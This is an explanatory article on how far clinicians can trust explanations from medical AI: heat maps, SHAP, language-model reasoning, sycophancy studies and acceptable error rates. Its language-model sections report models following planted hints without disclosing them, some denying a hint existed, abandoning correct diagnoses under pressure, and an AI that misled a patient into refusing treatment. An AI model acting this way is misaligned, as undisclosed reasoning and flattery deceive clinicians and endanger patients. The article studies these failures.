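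The most puzzling result was for support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. The network recognised them very well (AUC 0.969), but the hottest point of the heat map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. The network may have relied on the device while Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place. Or it may have relied on something else that often appears in X-rays of very sick patients, in which case the heat map correctly showed a flaw in the network. Saporta and colleagues say their measurements can't distinguish between these explanations. Their study therefore tests whether a heat map can direct a doctor to the disease, and tests faithfulness only indirectly.

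Results from 2026 look better, at least for narrower tasks. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines of tumours on 912 CT images. The average overlap was 0.72, where 1 means identical outlines, and the hottest point fell inside the outline 91% of the time. The few tumours that the maps missed were mostly very small or faint, which fits the earlier pattern. Saporta and colleagues had found an overlap of 0.163 for support devices, but the difference doesn't show that Grad-CAM itself has improved, because outlining a tumour on a CT image is easier for a heat map than finding a thin tube on a chest X-ray.

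The same method is still standard in chest X-ray research. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, another model from 2026, and found that 93% focused at least partly on the lungs or chest. They rated the maps 4.39 out of 5 on average for clinical plausibility, but found that 9% highlighted artefacts, which are image features unrelated to disease. The model had classified all 100 X-rays correctly, so it may have reached some correct answers for bad reasons, and the review did not include maps from cases the model got wrong. A plausible map also may not show what the model relied on. If a model relied on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a map that highlighted the lungs would score well with reviewers and hide the problem.

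### When two explanations disagree

A supplier has to choose one of these methods, and a different one might have given different reasons. Krishna and colleagues found in 2022 that popular methods often gave conflicting explanations of the same output, which they called the disagreement problem. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose when methods disagreed.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose an analyst runs LIME on Model A for the patient with both findings, and leaves out people with neither because they are too unlike him. The weighted sum that fits the remaining three risks gives 25 points to low LVEF and 30 to scar, while SHAP gave 15 and 20. Each LIME figure is the amount the risk would fall if that finding alone were removed, so LIME would have given the cardiologist the right answer after the radiologist's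 second look (40 − 30 = 10%). But LIME's figures would mislead her if she removed both findings, because the sum would give a risk of −15%. The two methods measure different things about the model, and the screen rarely shows which of these its figures represent.

Explanation methods may disagree less on images. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a paper on detecting tuberculosis, shows maps from Grad-CAM and another method, XRAI, for the same chest X-rays. The maps mostly highlight similar regions but sometimes differ in how large or severe the abnormality appears. The paper shows only a handful of examples, and both methods could be wrong even where they agree.

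Clinicians seem less worried than researchers when explanation methods disagree. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care units. They showed the participants a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may be deteriorating, and gives the three main reasons for each alert according to each of two methods. In one case, the first method's main reason was the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm, while the second method left that sign out. Most participants didn't mind as long as the alert was accurate, since they would examine the patient anyway.

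That attitude makes sense in intensive care, where a nurse can be at the bedside in a minute. But the researchers picked only correct alerts. In practice, nobody knows beforehand whether an alert is correct, and a reason that makes no sense could be the first sign that it is false. The attitude also doesn't apply to a three-year forecast like the man's 1%, which no examination can confirm.

Twelve of the 14 participants linked their trust to how well the system fitted their own thinking, and one preferred an explanation because it matched an existing belief about the patient. Choosing this way favours plausible explanations, which may not be faithful to the model. If the doctors working with the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s had compared two explanations of the neural network, one that listed asthma as lowering the risk and one that left asthma out, they would probably have preferred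 the second. But if the network had learned that asthma lowers the risk, only the first would have been faithful.

### What SHAP cannot guarantee

Better software might fix some of these problems, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it will not fix one of them. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares always add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and the baseline, as 15 and 20 did above. It is linear if each fact's share depends only on that fact's own effect whenever the model simply adds up separate effects. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually count as strengths.

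The cardiologist might want to know whether the predicted risk would rise or fall if the man's LVEF were slightly higher. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any share SHAP might give to LVEF, there is one model in which the risk rises near his value and another in which it falls, and both produce exactly that share. If all she has is the share, she can't tell which model she is dealing with. In the language of diagnostic tests, any rule for reading the answer off the share satisfies

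specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

in the worst case. Guessing achieves the same, so without further knowledge of the model she has no guarantee of doing better.

Suppose a model predicts more risk the further a patient's potassium is from normal, in either direction. A patient whose potassium is slightly high may still be closer to normal than most of the reference group, so SHAP correctly shows potassium lowering his risk. A doctor could easily take this to mean that more potassium would lower his risk further, when in the model it would raise it. SHAP compares him with other patients, but the doctor wants to know what would happen if his own potassium changed.

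The proof applies only when the model is flexible, as ordinary neural networks are, and the input can take many values, as LVEF and potassium can. It doesn't cover yes-or-no findings such as scar, although Models A and B show that similar problems can arise with them. It also doesn't apply to a model that is just a weighted sum, for which SHAP works well but isn't needed. The proof doesn't show that SHAP fails on every real model, since real training data might rule out the cases where it would fail.

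Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of them clinical. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output responded to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests used single pixels as inputs, so they provide little evidence about whether a heat map can pick out a whole region such as the heart.

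To find the right answers for these experiments, the researchers made 20 copies of each example, changed one input by a different amount in each copy, and ran the model on all of them. A clinician does the same on a small scale when she edits a value on the screen, which lets her test the model directly, without an explanation method. By changing two findings together, she could also discover an interaction like the one in Model A.

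This takes many runs when a model has many inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a test could need about 20,000 runs to detect a model's reaction to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time. A hospital can do this by computer, but a clinician can't do it by hand. Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then choosing a method that measures it. This is probably the most useful lesson of the debate for hospitals, because "explain this output" is too vague a request for anyone to check the answer.

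### Auditing a model and judging one output

Imperfect explanations have still exposed serious faults. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) used explanation methods to see what such networks relied on, and found that much of it had nothing to do with the lungs, such as the letter "R" at the edge of the image. The X-rays with and without COVID-19 had come from different sources, so the networks could use any feature that identified the source to predict the diagnosis. They were accurate on X-rays from the same sources but much less accurate at new hospitals.

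Accuracy tests often catch a model's reliance on a shortcut without any explanations, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that a shortcut can also work at a new hospital. If, say, staff at both hospitals use a portable X-ray machine for the sickest patients, a network that recognises the machine will score well at both, then fail when one hospital changes its routine. An audit with explanations can reveal this dependence while the accuracy figures are still high, which is the best argument for requiring an audit before a hospital adopts a system.

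An audit can tolerate errors in heat maps that a decision about one patient can't. In the PulmoX-Net review, nine maps in 100 highlighted artefacts. An auditor can compare such X-rays, look for what they have in common, cover it up and run the model again. If the outputs change, the auditor has found a shortcut, and the evidence for it no longer depends on the heat maps. Some of the nine may be Grad-CAM's mistakes, but these would waste an afternoon of the auditor's time at most.

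The cardiologist has only one X-ray, so she can't compare the heat map with those from other cases. If the map colours a pacemaker wire when the output is "enlarged heart", either the network used the wire or Grad-CAM misplaced the colour, and she can't tell which. If the map colours the heart, she knows only that this particular warning sign is absent. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* quotes the researchers who ran the chest X-ray comparison as saying that heat maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". The 2026 CT results weaken that conclusion for tumours, where the colour usually lands in the right place, but they don't show whether the network's use of that place was sound.

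Audits can also miss shortcuts. A heat map can reveal a shortcut in one part of the image, such as a letter or a cable. It is much worse at revealing one spread over the whole image, such as the brightness typical of a certain scanner, because there is no particular place to highlight. Auditors also have to recognise that a highlighted feature is irrelevant, which is easy with a letter but much harder with a patch of lung.

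### Who can use the explanation

Even a faithful explanation is useful only to someone who can judge it. The clinicians whom Röber and colleagues interviewed clearly preferred importance scores like those from SHAP to counterfactuals and readable rules, because they could understand a bar chart at a glance. Some distrusted the charts because they were so simple. One asked whether it was really that simple, and another found it almost impossible to believe such a simple account of a complex decision. Their suspicion was justified, because two Shapley values can leave out a great deal.

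A European project is developing a deep learning system to detect cachexia, a dangerous loss of muscle and often fat, at an early stage in people with lung cancer. The system uses PET/CT scans, which combine a map of the body's sugar use with detailed X-ray pictures. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany who deal with the condition, including cancer doctors, palliative care doctors and specialists in nuclear medicine. Seven said that an explanation with each alert was essential, and four said it would be nice to have.

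The researchers then showed the clinicians a mock SHAP display for an imaginary patient. It gave the five measurements that had counted most towards the alert, each with a percentage, above a longer list. The measurements described parts of the body such as the pancreas, the fat of the torso and the iliopsoas, a muscle that runs from the lower spine to the thigh. Seven clinicians said they were familiar with all the measurements and five with some, but on further questioning several turned out to know little more than the names. Ten said they could not use the display to judge whether the alert was valid, and the two who said they could both worked in nuclear medicine.

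The study was small and used an invented case. Training might have helped, and a display built on weight loss and blood tests would have suited more of these doctors. But even if the percentages had been perfectly faithful to the model, a cancer doctor would still not have known whether that much weight on the iliopsoas was reasonable. One clinician said they could check the alert only after seeing whether the patient developed cachexia.

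The specialists who could read the display usually don't treat these patients. One of them expected that colleagues mostly read only the conclusion of a nuclear medicine report, so an explanation earlier in it might never reach the doctor who has to act on the alert. Several clinicians had wanted explanations partly to pass the reasons on to patients, which this display would not have let them do. A cardiologist who doesn't read heart scans herself would be in much the same position if a system justified its 1% with measurements of scar texture. She could ask a radiologist whether the measurements make sense, if there is time before she has to decide.

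## Questioning a language model about its answer

The language model that read the man's clinic letters advised that an ICD could wait because his heart function might still recover. If his cardiologist types "why?", she gets a fluent reply within seconds, in terms she uses every day. The reply is much easier to follow than a SHAP display, but it may be no more faithful to how the model reached its answer.

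### Where the reasons come from

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next given all the text so far, and adding it. When the cardiologist asks why, the software adds her question to the conversation, which already contains the letters and the recommendation, and the model continues from there. Its training text included many explanations of medical decisions, so it can easily produce the reasons a doctor would give for waiting. Nothing in this process makes it check those reasons against the calculation that produced the recommendation. Even if the recommendation depended on a stray remark in one of the letters, the model could still write about recovery, because that is what doctors usually write when they advise waiting.

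Reasons that a model gives after its answer can't have influenced that answer. At best they are an accurate account of it.

Many recent models also write out their working before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This working is more likely to be the real reasoning than an explanation written afterwards, because each new word depends on the text already written, so the working can change the answer. But a model may also lean towards an answer from the start and write working that leads to it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports that the leading commercial providers withhold the full text, so the cardiologist may not see all of the working.

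A cited source is different because it exists outside the model. If the model cites a guideline, the cardiologist can read it to check whether it supports waiting. If it does, that support is real even if the model didn't use the guideline to produce its recommendation.

### How researchers test written reasons

Researchers test faithfulness by changing the text a model reads and checking whether its answer and reasons change, much as others tested heat maps by scrambling networks. Suppose one of the man's letters includes a junior doctor's remark that the ICD can probably wait. A tester deletes the remark and reruns the model several times, because it can give different answers to identical text. If the model now consistently recommends an ICD, the remark determined its earlier answer, and the reasons it gave then were unfaithful, however sensible they sounded, because they mentioned only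 recovery.

The tester can also change the clinical detail on which the stated reason depends. If the man's heart attack were four years ago in the letters instead of four months ago, his heart would be much less likely to recover, and a model relying on recovery should change its advice. If it still recommends waiting, it probably wasn't relying on recovery. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than a changed one, because a second reason may have been enough by itself to produce the same advice.

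Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the test with a planted suggestion in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). When they added text that favoured a particular answer, the models' answers shifted towards that answer, but the written reasoning didn't mention the added text. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried similar hints on models trained to write long working before they answer. The rate at which the working mentioned the hint was often below 20%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although the hint had affected their answers.

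### What the medical tests found

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Unaided, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the researchers added a line stating that a wrong option was correct, GPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the added line in about half of these cases, and the other two models' almost never did. The wrong answers are less surprising than the failure to mention the line, because a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat the line as an instruction.

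In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked the models to quote the phrase in the question that supported each step of their reasoning. They then masked one phrase at a time, which changed the answer in only about 10% of cases. This could mean that the stated steps had little effect on the answer, but it could also be because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and an unusual blood smear. With the silver hair masked, a model could reach the right diagnosis from the smear, even if it had originally used the hair in its reasoning. The researchers accept that masking one phrase at a time underestimates how much the steps matter.

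Linzmayer and Elhadad ran a much larger test, with 8,627 questions. To the questions they added either a made-up clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct. Users can see the full working of two of the models tested, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The third was GPT-5.4, a commercial model whose working OpenAI withholds. The researchers checked what the models disclosed on a subset of 1,153 questions.

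| | Small DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after a made-up claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Final response did not mention the made-up claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Final response did not mention the bare assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The assertion contained no medical content, but it misled the models more often than the made-up evidence did, and they mentioned it less often in their responses. The two open models mentioned the added sentence far more often in their working than in their responses, leaving it out of the working only 2% to 19% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found the same gap in 12 models with visible working. In 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer, the models mentioned the hint only in their working 55% of the time, and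 in neither the working nor the response 12% of the time.

A hint can also influence a model's answer through its written reasoning without being mentioned there. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 examples of reasoning in which the small DeepSeek model had reached the planted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each example off at various points, added the first part to a copy of the question without the hint, and let the model finish. The model still tended to reach the wrong answer, so the hint was influencing the answer through the reasoning text. The wrong answer typically became more likely than not about a third of the way through the reasoning when the hint was a made-up claim, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. A doctor reading such reasoning would see a series of slightly slanted steps without any explanation of why they were slanted.

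These omissions are not necessarily deceptive. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A short account has to leave things out, and a model might use a hint to choose where to look and then find a genuine medical reason there. But the cardiologist needs to know whether a colleague's remark decided the recommendation, so an account that omits this is little use to her, even if researchers would call it faithful.

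A model's written reasoning is still useful. Linzmayer and Elhadad asked a weaker model to spot answers that something other than the clinical evidence had influenced. It caught 78% of them from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers. It caught at most 32% from any model's final response. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers had used the same data to tell it what to look for. In 2026, developers also treated written reasoning as informative enough to monitor, though not as a guarantee, and OpenAI's August safety plan relied on software that reads it and interrupts dangerous activity.

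### When the clinician objects

If the cardiologist disagrees with the advice to wait, she can tell the model so. Ideally the model would change its answer only when she is right, but models tend to agree with the user either way, which researchers call sycophancy. The studies below all used simulated objectors, so they measure how models respond to objections but not how often real doctors' objections are wrong.

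*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.2 million trials of five models that hospitals could run on their own computers. In half of them, a user contradicted the model with a false claim after it had answered. The models abandoned a right answer in 7.0% of these challenges, and in 9.0% when the user claimed to be a physician. The rate ranged from 0.4% for gpt-oss-120b to 14.1% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The false claim was less effective when the user backed it with made-up guidelines (5.7%) than when the user offered no support (8.7%). When the claim came with the original question instead, made-up guidelines made it more effective (3.1% against 2.0%). This may be because the models spent more of their reasoning assessing made-up evidence when it arrived after their answer than when it arrived with the question.

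Models can be much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a senior doctor repeatedly challenges it. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 800 questions, challenging them up to three times on each. GPT-4o abandoned 16% of its correct answers when the user repeatedly asked it to check, and 96% when the user posed as the chief of medicine. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 kept most of their correct answers in the same test. Models that read medical images have the same weakness. In a test reported in *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 46% of its correct answers and GPT-4.1 reversed 59%. Posing as a senior physician was again the most effective form of pressure.

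Newer models do better, but they still often change a diagnosis when a patient doubts it. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested models on 1,391 cases with a simulated patient who added no new medical facts. When the patient only expressed doubt, over three turns, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 48% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 63%. When the patient asked a neutral question instead, they changed it in 8% and 20%. Some of the dropped diagnoses were wrong to begin with, and the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which might have helped. Medical training did help. After the patient expressed doubt, Google's Gemma changed its diagnosis in 92% of conversations, compared with 41% for MedGemma, a medical version of the same model.

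The models rarely corrected a mistake unless the objection contained the right answer. When the simulated patient proposed a wrong diagnosis, the models moved from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in only 0.9% of conversations. When the patient proposed the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected itself in 6.7% of conversations on exam-style cases, or about one in six of those it had started with a wrong diagnosis. In the same conversations, it dropped a quarter of the diagnoses it had got right, so the patient's objections made it less accurate overall. Manoranjan and colleagues suspect that some of their simulated patients argued against the model's diagnosis even when they agreed with it.

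A small Llama model made the same correction in 52% of conversations, but it accepted wrong diagnoses almost as readily as right ones. A high correction rate may therefore show only that a model is agreeable. Training a model to stand firm can also make it reject valid corrections. Xiao and colleagues developed a method that cut the share of right answers a small Llama model abandoned from 98% to 0.2%, but in a separate test, models trained this way accepted only 60% of valid corrections backed by clinical evidence. Models trained with another method accepted 98% but were much worse at resisting baseless pressure.

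The model's agreement is therefore very weak evidence that the cardiologist is right once she has told it her opinion. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's test, a bare assertion from an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 percentage points, while the same assertion from a patient raised it by only 4. If she writes that she thinks the man needs an ICD and the model agrees, it may just be repeating her view. A loaded question carries a similar risk. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *When helpfulness backfires* that models gave false medical information in response to illogical requests, even when they had the knowledge to spot the problem. If she mistakenly asked why the man's normal LVEF makes an ICD unnecessary, the model might answer the question without correcting her mistake.

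To find out whether his brother's sudden death at 40 affects the model's advice, she would do better to test the model than to argue with it. She can start a new conversation, add the death to the letters as a plain fact, and ask for a recommendation without giving her own. If the advice changes in several runs with the death included and not in several runs without it, the death made the difference. The test takes perhaps ten minutes. She still has to judge whether the model's response to the death is right.

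Asking the model how sure it is won't help much. Manoranjan and colleagues had each model rate its confidence in its diagnoses from 1 to 5, and the leading diagnosis nearly always got a 4 or 5. For six models, they could also calculate the probability the model gave each diagnosis. The average rating was 4.6 for the diagnoses with the lowest probabilities and 4.9 for those with the highest.

### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

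Most tests of medical models mark only the final answer, so a model can score well with bad reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues had three models answer 30 questions that members of the public had posted on an online medical forum. Five physicians rated each reply for logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, and flagged made-up facts and mistakes that were corrected without acknowledgement. They flagged very few of either, with made-up facts in under 1% of ratings for every model. ChatGPT scored highest on accuracy and completeness and lowest on potential harm. Ten people without medical training also rated the replies, and their ratings hardly differed between models.

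With so few raters and questions, the physicians' ratings are weak evidence of how the models rank. They also can't show whether the reasoning was faithful, because the physicians could judge only whether it was good medicine. In the exam-style test, the same three models usually followed a wrong hint, and two of them almost never mentioned it. A model could therefore get good marks for reasoning that had little to do with its answer.

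Afolabi and colleagues describe a 2025 test in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had worked out the diagnosis from the symptoms should have chosen this option, since the diagnosis was no longer listed. Accuracy fell substantially in every model tested, which suggests that the models had partly relied on recognising familiar pairs of questions and answers. Such a test is useful to a hospital choosing a model because it does not require seeing the model's reasoning or convening a panel of physicians.

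### Checking the sources

If the model cites a source, the cardiologist can check its advice without trusting its account of itself. She has to find out whether the source exists, supports the claim and applies to her patient. Suppose the model changes its advice and cites MADIT II in favour of an ICD. The trial is real and did find a benefit, but it only enrolled patients with an LVEF of 30% or less, and this man's is higher. SCD-HeFT, with its limit of 35%, would be a better source. A doctor who knows the field could work this out in a few minutes, but a patient probably couldn't.

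Manoranjan and colleagues describe the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. An AI system convinced him, wrongly, that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his oncologist recommended would make it worse. The system had cited a study, which allowed his son to expose the mistake by getting opinions from two of the doctors who wrote it. Both contradicted the AI, which had misdescribed their work. But by then Riley trusted the AI more than he trusted them, and he still refused treatment. When he relented, it was too late to save him.

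The cardiologist can't rely on the model to check a source's numbers. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much a source influenced several models' judgements. Sources with impossible statistics had about as much influence as sources with valid ones, even when the models reasoned first. The models responded to whether a source sounded methodical.

### What questioning can still do

Some questions are useful even if the reply is unfaithful. The cardiologist can ask the model to list the facts in the letters that bear on its advice, with their dates. If the list omits the recent LVEF, she can add it and run the model again. If the list includes it, she still doesn't know whether the model used it, so a list with no errors should reassure her much less than an error should worry her.

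A stated reason can also be medically sound, however the model produced it. Hearts sometimes recover in the months after a diagnosis, so the advice to wait gives the clinician a reason to compare the patient's two scans. If his LVEF has risen from 25% to 33%, it may rise further, and a repeat scan in a few weeks might be sensible. If it was 33% at discharge and is still 33% after four months on the recommended drugs, the case for waiting is weak. In both cases she is relying on the scans, so she can defend her decision without knowing why the model gave its advice. But a fluent reason may persuade her before she looks at them, a risk that trials of doctors working with AI advice have tested.

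## Checking performance and setting an acceptable error rate

A hospital can measure how often an AI system is wrong without an explanation of its outputs. Staff compare the outputs with the correct answers for enough patients and count the errors. Someone then has to decide what error rate is acceptable. A radiology department in Copenhagen realized on its first day with an AI tool that it didn't know what rate it would accept.

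### The first patient

In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) describe how Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital introduced a tool that diagnoses osteoarthritis, a disease in which a joint breaks down, from knee X-rays. The tool was meant to assist a person reading the X-ray, but the department let it sort patients without immediate supervision, and a specialist radiologist or radiographer read the images later. The team had spent almost a year planning this and had compared the tool with the hospital's own specialists, with good results. Then the tool misclassified the first patient "for no obvious reasons". Nobody's life was at risk, but the diagnosis determined which treatment the patient would get. The team members were surprised by their own scepticism after this one error.

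Galsgaard and Buch give a more detailed account of what is very probably the same event, at an unnamed hospital, in *Sorting Out Agencies in AI-supported Radiological Work Practices*. Within 25 seconds the tool returned a diagnosis, with arrows on the image, a severity grade and some text. If it found no osteoarthritis, the patient had an MRI scan within two hours. It found osteoarthritis in the first patient, but a supervising radiographer looked at the X-ray, disagreed, and stopped a colleague from giving the patient the diagnosis. A senior radiologist also saw no osteoarthritis, and the patient went for an MRI.

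The supervisor caught the error by reading the X-ray, and the account does not mention the arrows and text. When the supervisor asked the developer what had gone wrong, the developer said only that the cause was probably technical. The team considered having a person verify every output, but this would have used up the time the tool was supposed to save. They kept the original plan and relied on radiologists to review the images within two to three weeks.

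### What the staff would accept

At a morning conference in February 2022, the Copenhagen team asked radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators how often mistakes would be acceptable from people reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then from AI models. The analysis covered 44 of the 45 who answered both questions. On average, they would accept errors in 11.3% of cases from people and 6.8% from AI. If staff held both to the same standard, a gap this large would occur by chance in about two in a thousand surveys (p = 0.002).

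This is a weak basis for setting a limit. Everyone answered the question about people first, which may have influenced their answer about AI, and the team didn't record whether an answer came from a radiologist or a secretary. Lenskjold and colleagues add that their staff knew a lot about AI, so other departments might trust it less. The result also depends on excluding one outlier, who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from people and 80% from AI. Including that person shrinks the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3. Recalculating from the published averages then gives a p-value between 0.07 and 0.08, which most researchers would not treat as a clear difference. The 80% may well have been a misunderstanding, but the study needs repeating.

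The limits also look strict compared with human error rates. Lenskjold and colleagues cite rates of 3% to 6% for X-rays in general and 10% to 14% for deciding whether a knee has osteoarthritis. The tool's error rate in validation was 13%, which is about the same as people's but almost twice what the staff would accept from it.

Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff may fear for their jobs or distrust a black box, and that human colleagues have built up goodwill, which makes their mistakes easier to forgive.

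### What the case supports

Lenskjold and colleagues argue that AI doesn't necessarily have to make fewer errors than people, as long as it meets reasonable standards and helps departments that are short of staff. They recommend transparent and explainable AI, a fallback process for when it fails, and benchmark tools for measuring and reviewing surprising results. They also want staff to understand AI and hospitals to be able to retrain a tool for their own patients. They treat explainability mainly as a way to earn trust, and don't argue that a clinician must be able to dispute the AI's reasoning before acting. In their own workflow, nobody had to read the X-ray before the tool's result took effect.

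Their case could still serve as the starting point for that stronger argument:

| Step in the argument | Support from the Copenhagen article |
|---|---|
| A tool can pass validation and still make errors in use | Yes, the first patient is an example |
| Some errors surprise clinicians, who can't tell why they happened | Yes, though from one case |
| An overall error rate doesn't reveal which outputs are wrong | Not stated, but true of any error rate |
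| Clinicians who can question the reasoning catch errors they would otherwise miss | No evidence |
| Clinicians must therefore be able to question the reasoning before they act | Not claimed |

Whether clinicians must be able to question an AI's reasoning depends on whether doing so catches errors. The case is slight evidence that it doesn't, since the supervisor needed only the X-ray. But if nobody nearby had been able to read the X-ray, the arrows and text might have been the only warning, so a single case can't settle the question.

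Later papers from the group cover other subjects. *Constructing a Clinical Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis Database Using Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Lenskjold, Brejnebøl and colleagues) describes how four AI tools were used to turn six years of knee X-rays into a research database. *Performance and change impact analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence tool* (Brejnebøl, Boesen and colleagues, 2024) evaluates how well such a tool grades osteoarthritis and measures the space in the joint. Anyone who cites the Copenhagen case to support a duty to challenge AI reasoning is adding the last two steps themselves.

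### How much one error proves

The team's loss of confidence was understandable, but one error is very little evidence about the tool's true error rate. Suppose that rate was either 13%, as in validation, or the 6.8% that staff would accept. An error on the first patient is about 1.9 times as likely at the higher rate (13 / 6.8). If the team had thought the two rates equally likely beforehand, it should now give the higher one a probability of about 66%. A good start would also have been weak evidence, because a tool with a 13% error rate still has about a 25% chance of getting its first ten patients right.

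Larger numbers do separate the rates. If 13% of the reviewed cases turn out to be errors, the range of true rates that fits the data (the 95% confidence interval) narrows as follows:

| Cases reviewed | Errors | 95% interval | Rules out 6.8%? | Rules out 11.3%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 6.4% to 19.6% | No | No |
| 200 | 26 | 8.3% to 17.7% | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 260 | 11.5% to 14.5% | Yes | Yes |

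The result for 100 cases is borderline. The table uses the simplest formula, but Wilson's more accurate one puts the lower end of the range at 7.8%, just above the staff's limit. The hospital's own validation was about this size. Brejnebøl, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for radiographic knee osteoarthritis*, tested the tool on 99 knees from 50 patients. Two knees from one patient tend to be alike, so this was weaker evidence than 99 knees from different patients would have been. The hospital would have needed well over a thousand cases to tell whether the tool met even the staff's limit for people.

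The supervisor later regretted stopping the procedure instead of waiting to see how the tool did next time. Overruling the tool was surely right for that patient, who had no osteoarthritis. Waiting before deciding the tool's future also made sense, provided that the team had a rule for when to stop using it. The team could have decided in advance to suspend the tool if it got 20 of the first 100 cases wrong, so that nobody had to decide on the first morning whether the whole project had failed. A tool with a true error rate of 13% would reach that number only about 3% of the time, whereas one with a rate of 26% would reach it more than 90% of the time.

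### Choosing the limit

An error rate depends on who decides what the right answer is. In the validation, the right answer was the joint opinion of two consultants. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the tool scored 0.88 against that joint opinion, and the two consultants scored 0.89 against each other. A different pair of consultants might have agreed with the tool on some of its "errors". Lenskjold and colleagues also note that experts still debate how well the X-ray criteria reflect the patient's actual condition.

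The survey questions did not distinguish between the two kinds of error, which have different consequences. If the tool misses osteoarthritis, the patient has an MRI scan that may be unnecessary. If it wrongly reports osteoarthritis, the patient may go home with a wrong diagnosis until a radiologist reviews the image. A department could reasonably accept far more missed cases than false diagnoses.

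AI tools also make mistakes that almost no radiologist would. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* describes a test of an AI tool and 26 radiologists on the same X-rays. The tool misread 14 of the 148 that more than 90% of the radiologists read correctly. In one, it marked a fracture in a child's shoulder that all 26 radiologists had correctly read as normal. Such errors do little harm if a radiologist looks at the image, because they are easy to spot. If nobody looks, they are more worrying than a similar number of errors on difficult images.

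AI's errors repeat, which is a better reason for stricter limits on it than job fears or lack of goodwill. In the validation, the knee tool gave identical grades when it read the same images again, while the consultants sometimes changed theirs. A tired radiologist may not repeat a slip the next day, but a fixed tool will make the same mistake for every sufficiently similar patient until someone updates it, and running it again won't reveal the problem.

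Without the tool, however, patients may wait a long time for someone to read their images, as they often did at the hospital in Galsgaard and Buch's study before it introduced its tool. If radiologists are scarce, a slightly less accurate answer today may do more good than a better one in three weeks. This argument is strongest where a person reads the image later, as in Copenhagen, because most errors then cause a delay rather than a lasting misdiagnosis. Without that later reading, 13% would be much harder to defend. Patients, whom the survey left out, might also accept a different error rate.

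### Testing the Epic sepsis model from outside

The best-known example of a widely used tool failing an outside test is an American model for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems released the model in 2018. More than half of American hospitals use the company's record software. The model calculates a risk score from the patient's record every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

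*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a model already used by hundreds of hospitals on data from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. The model set off alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an early warning is meant to help.

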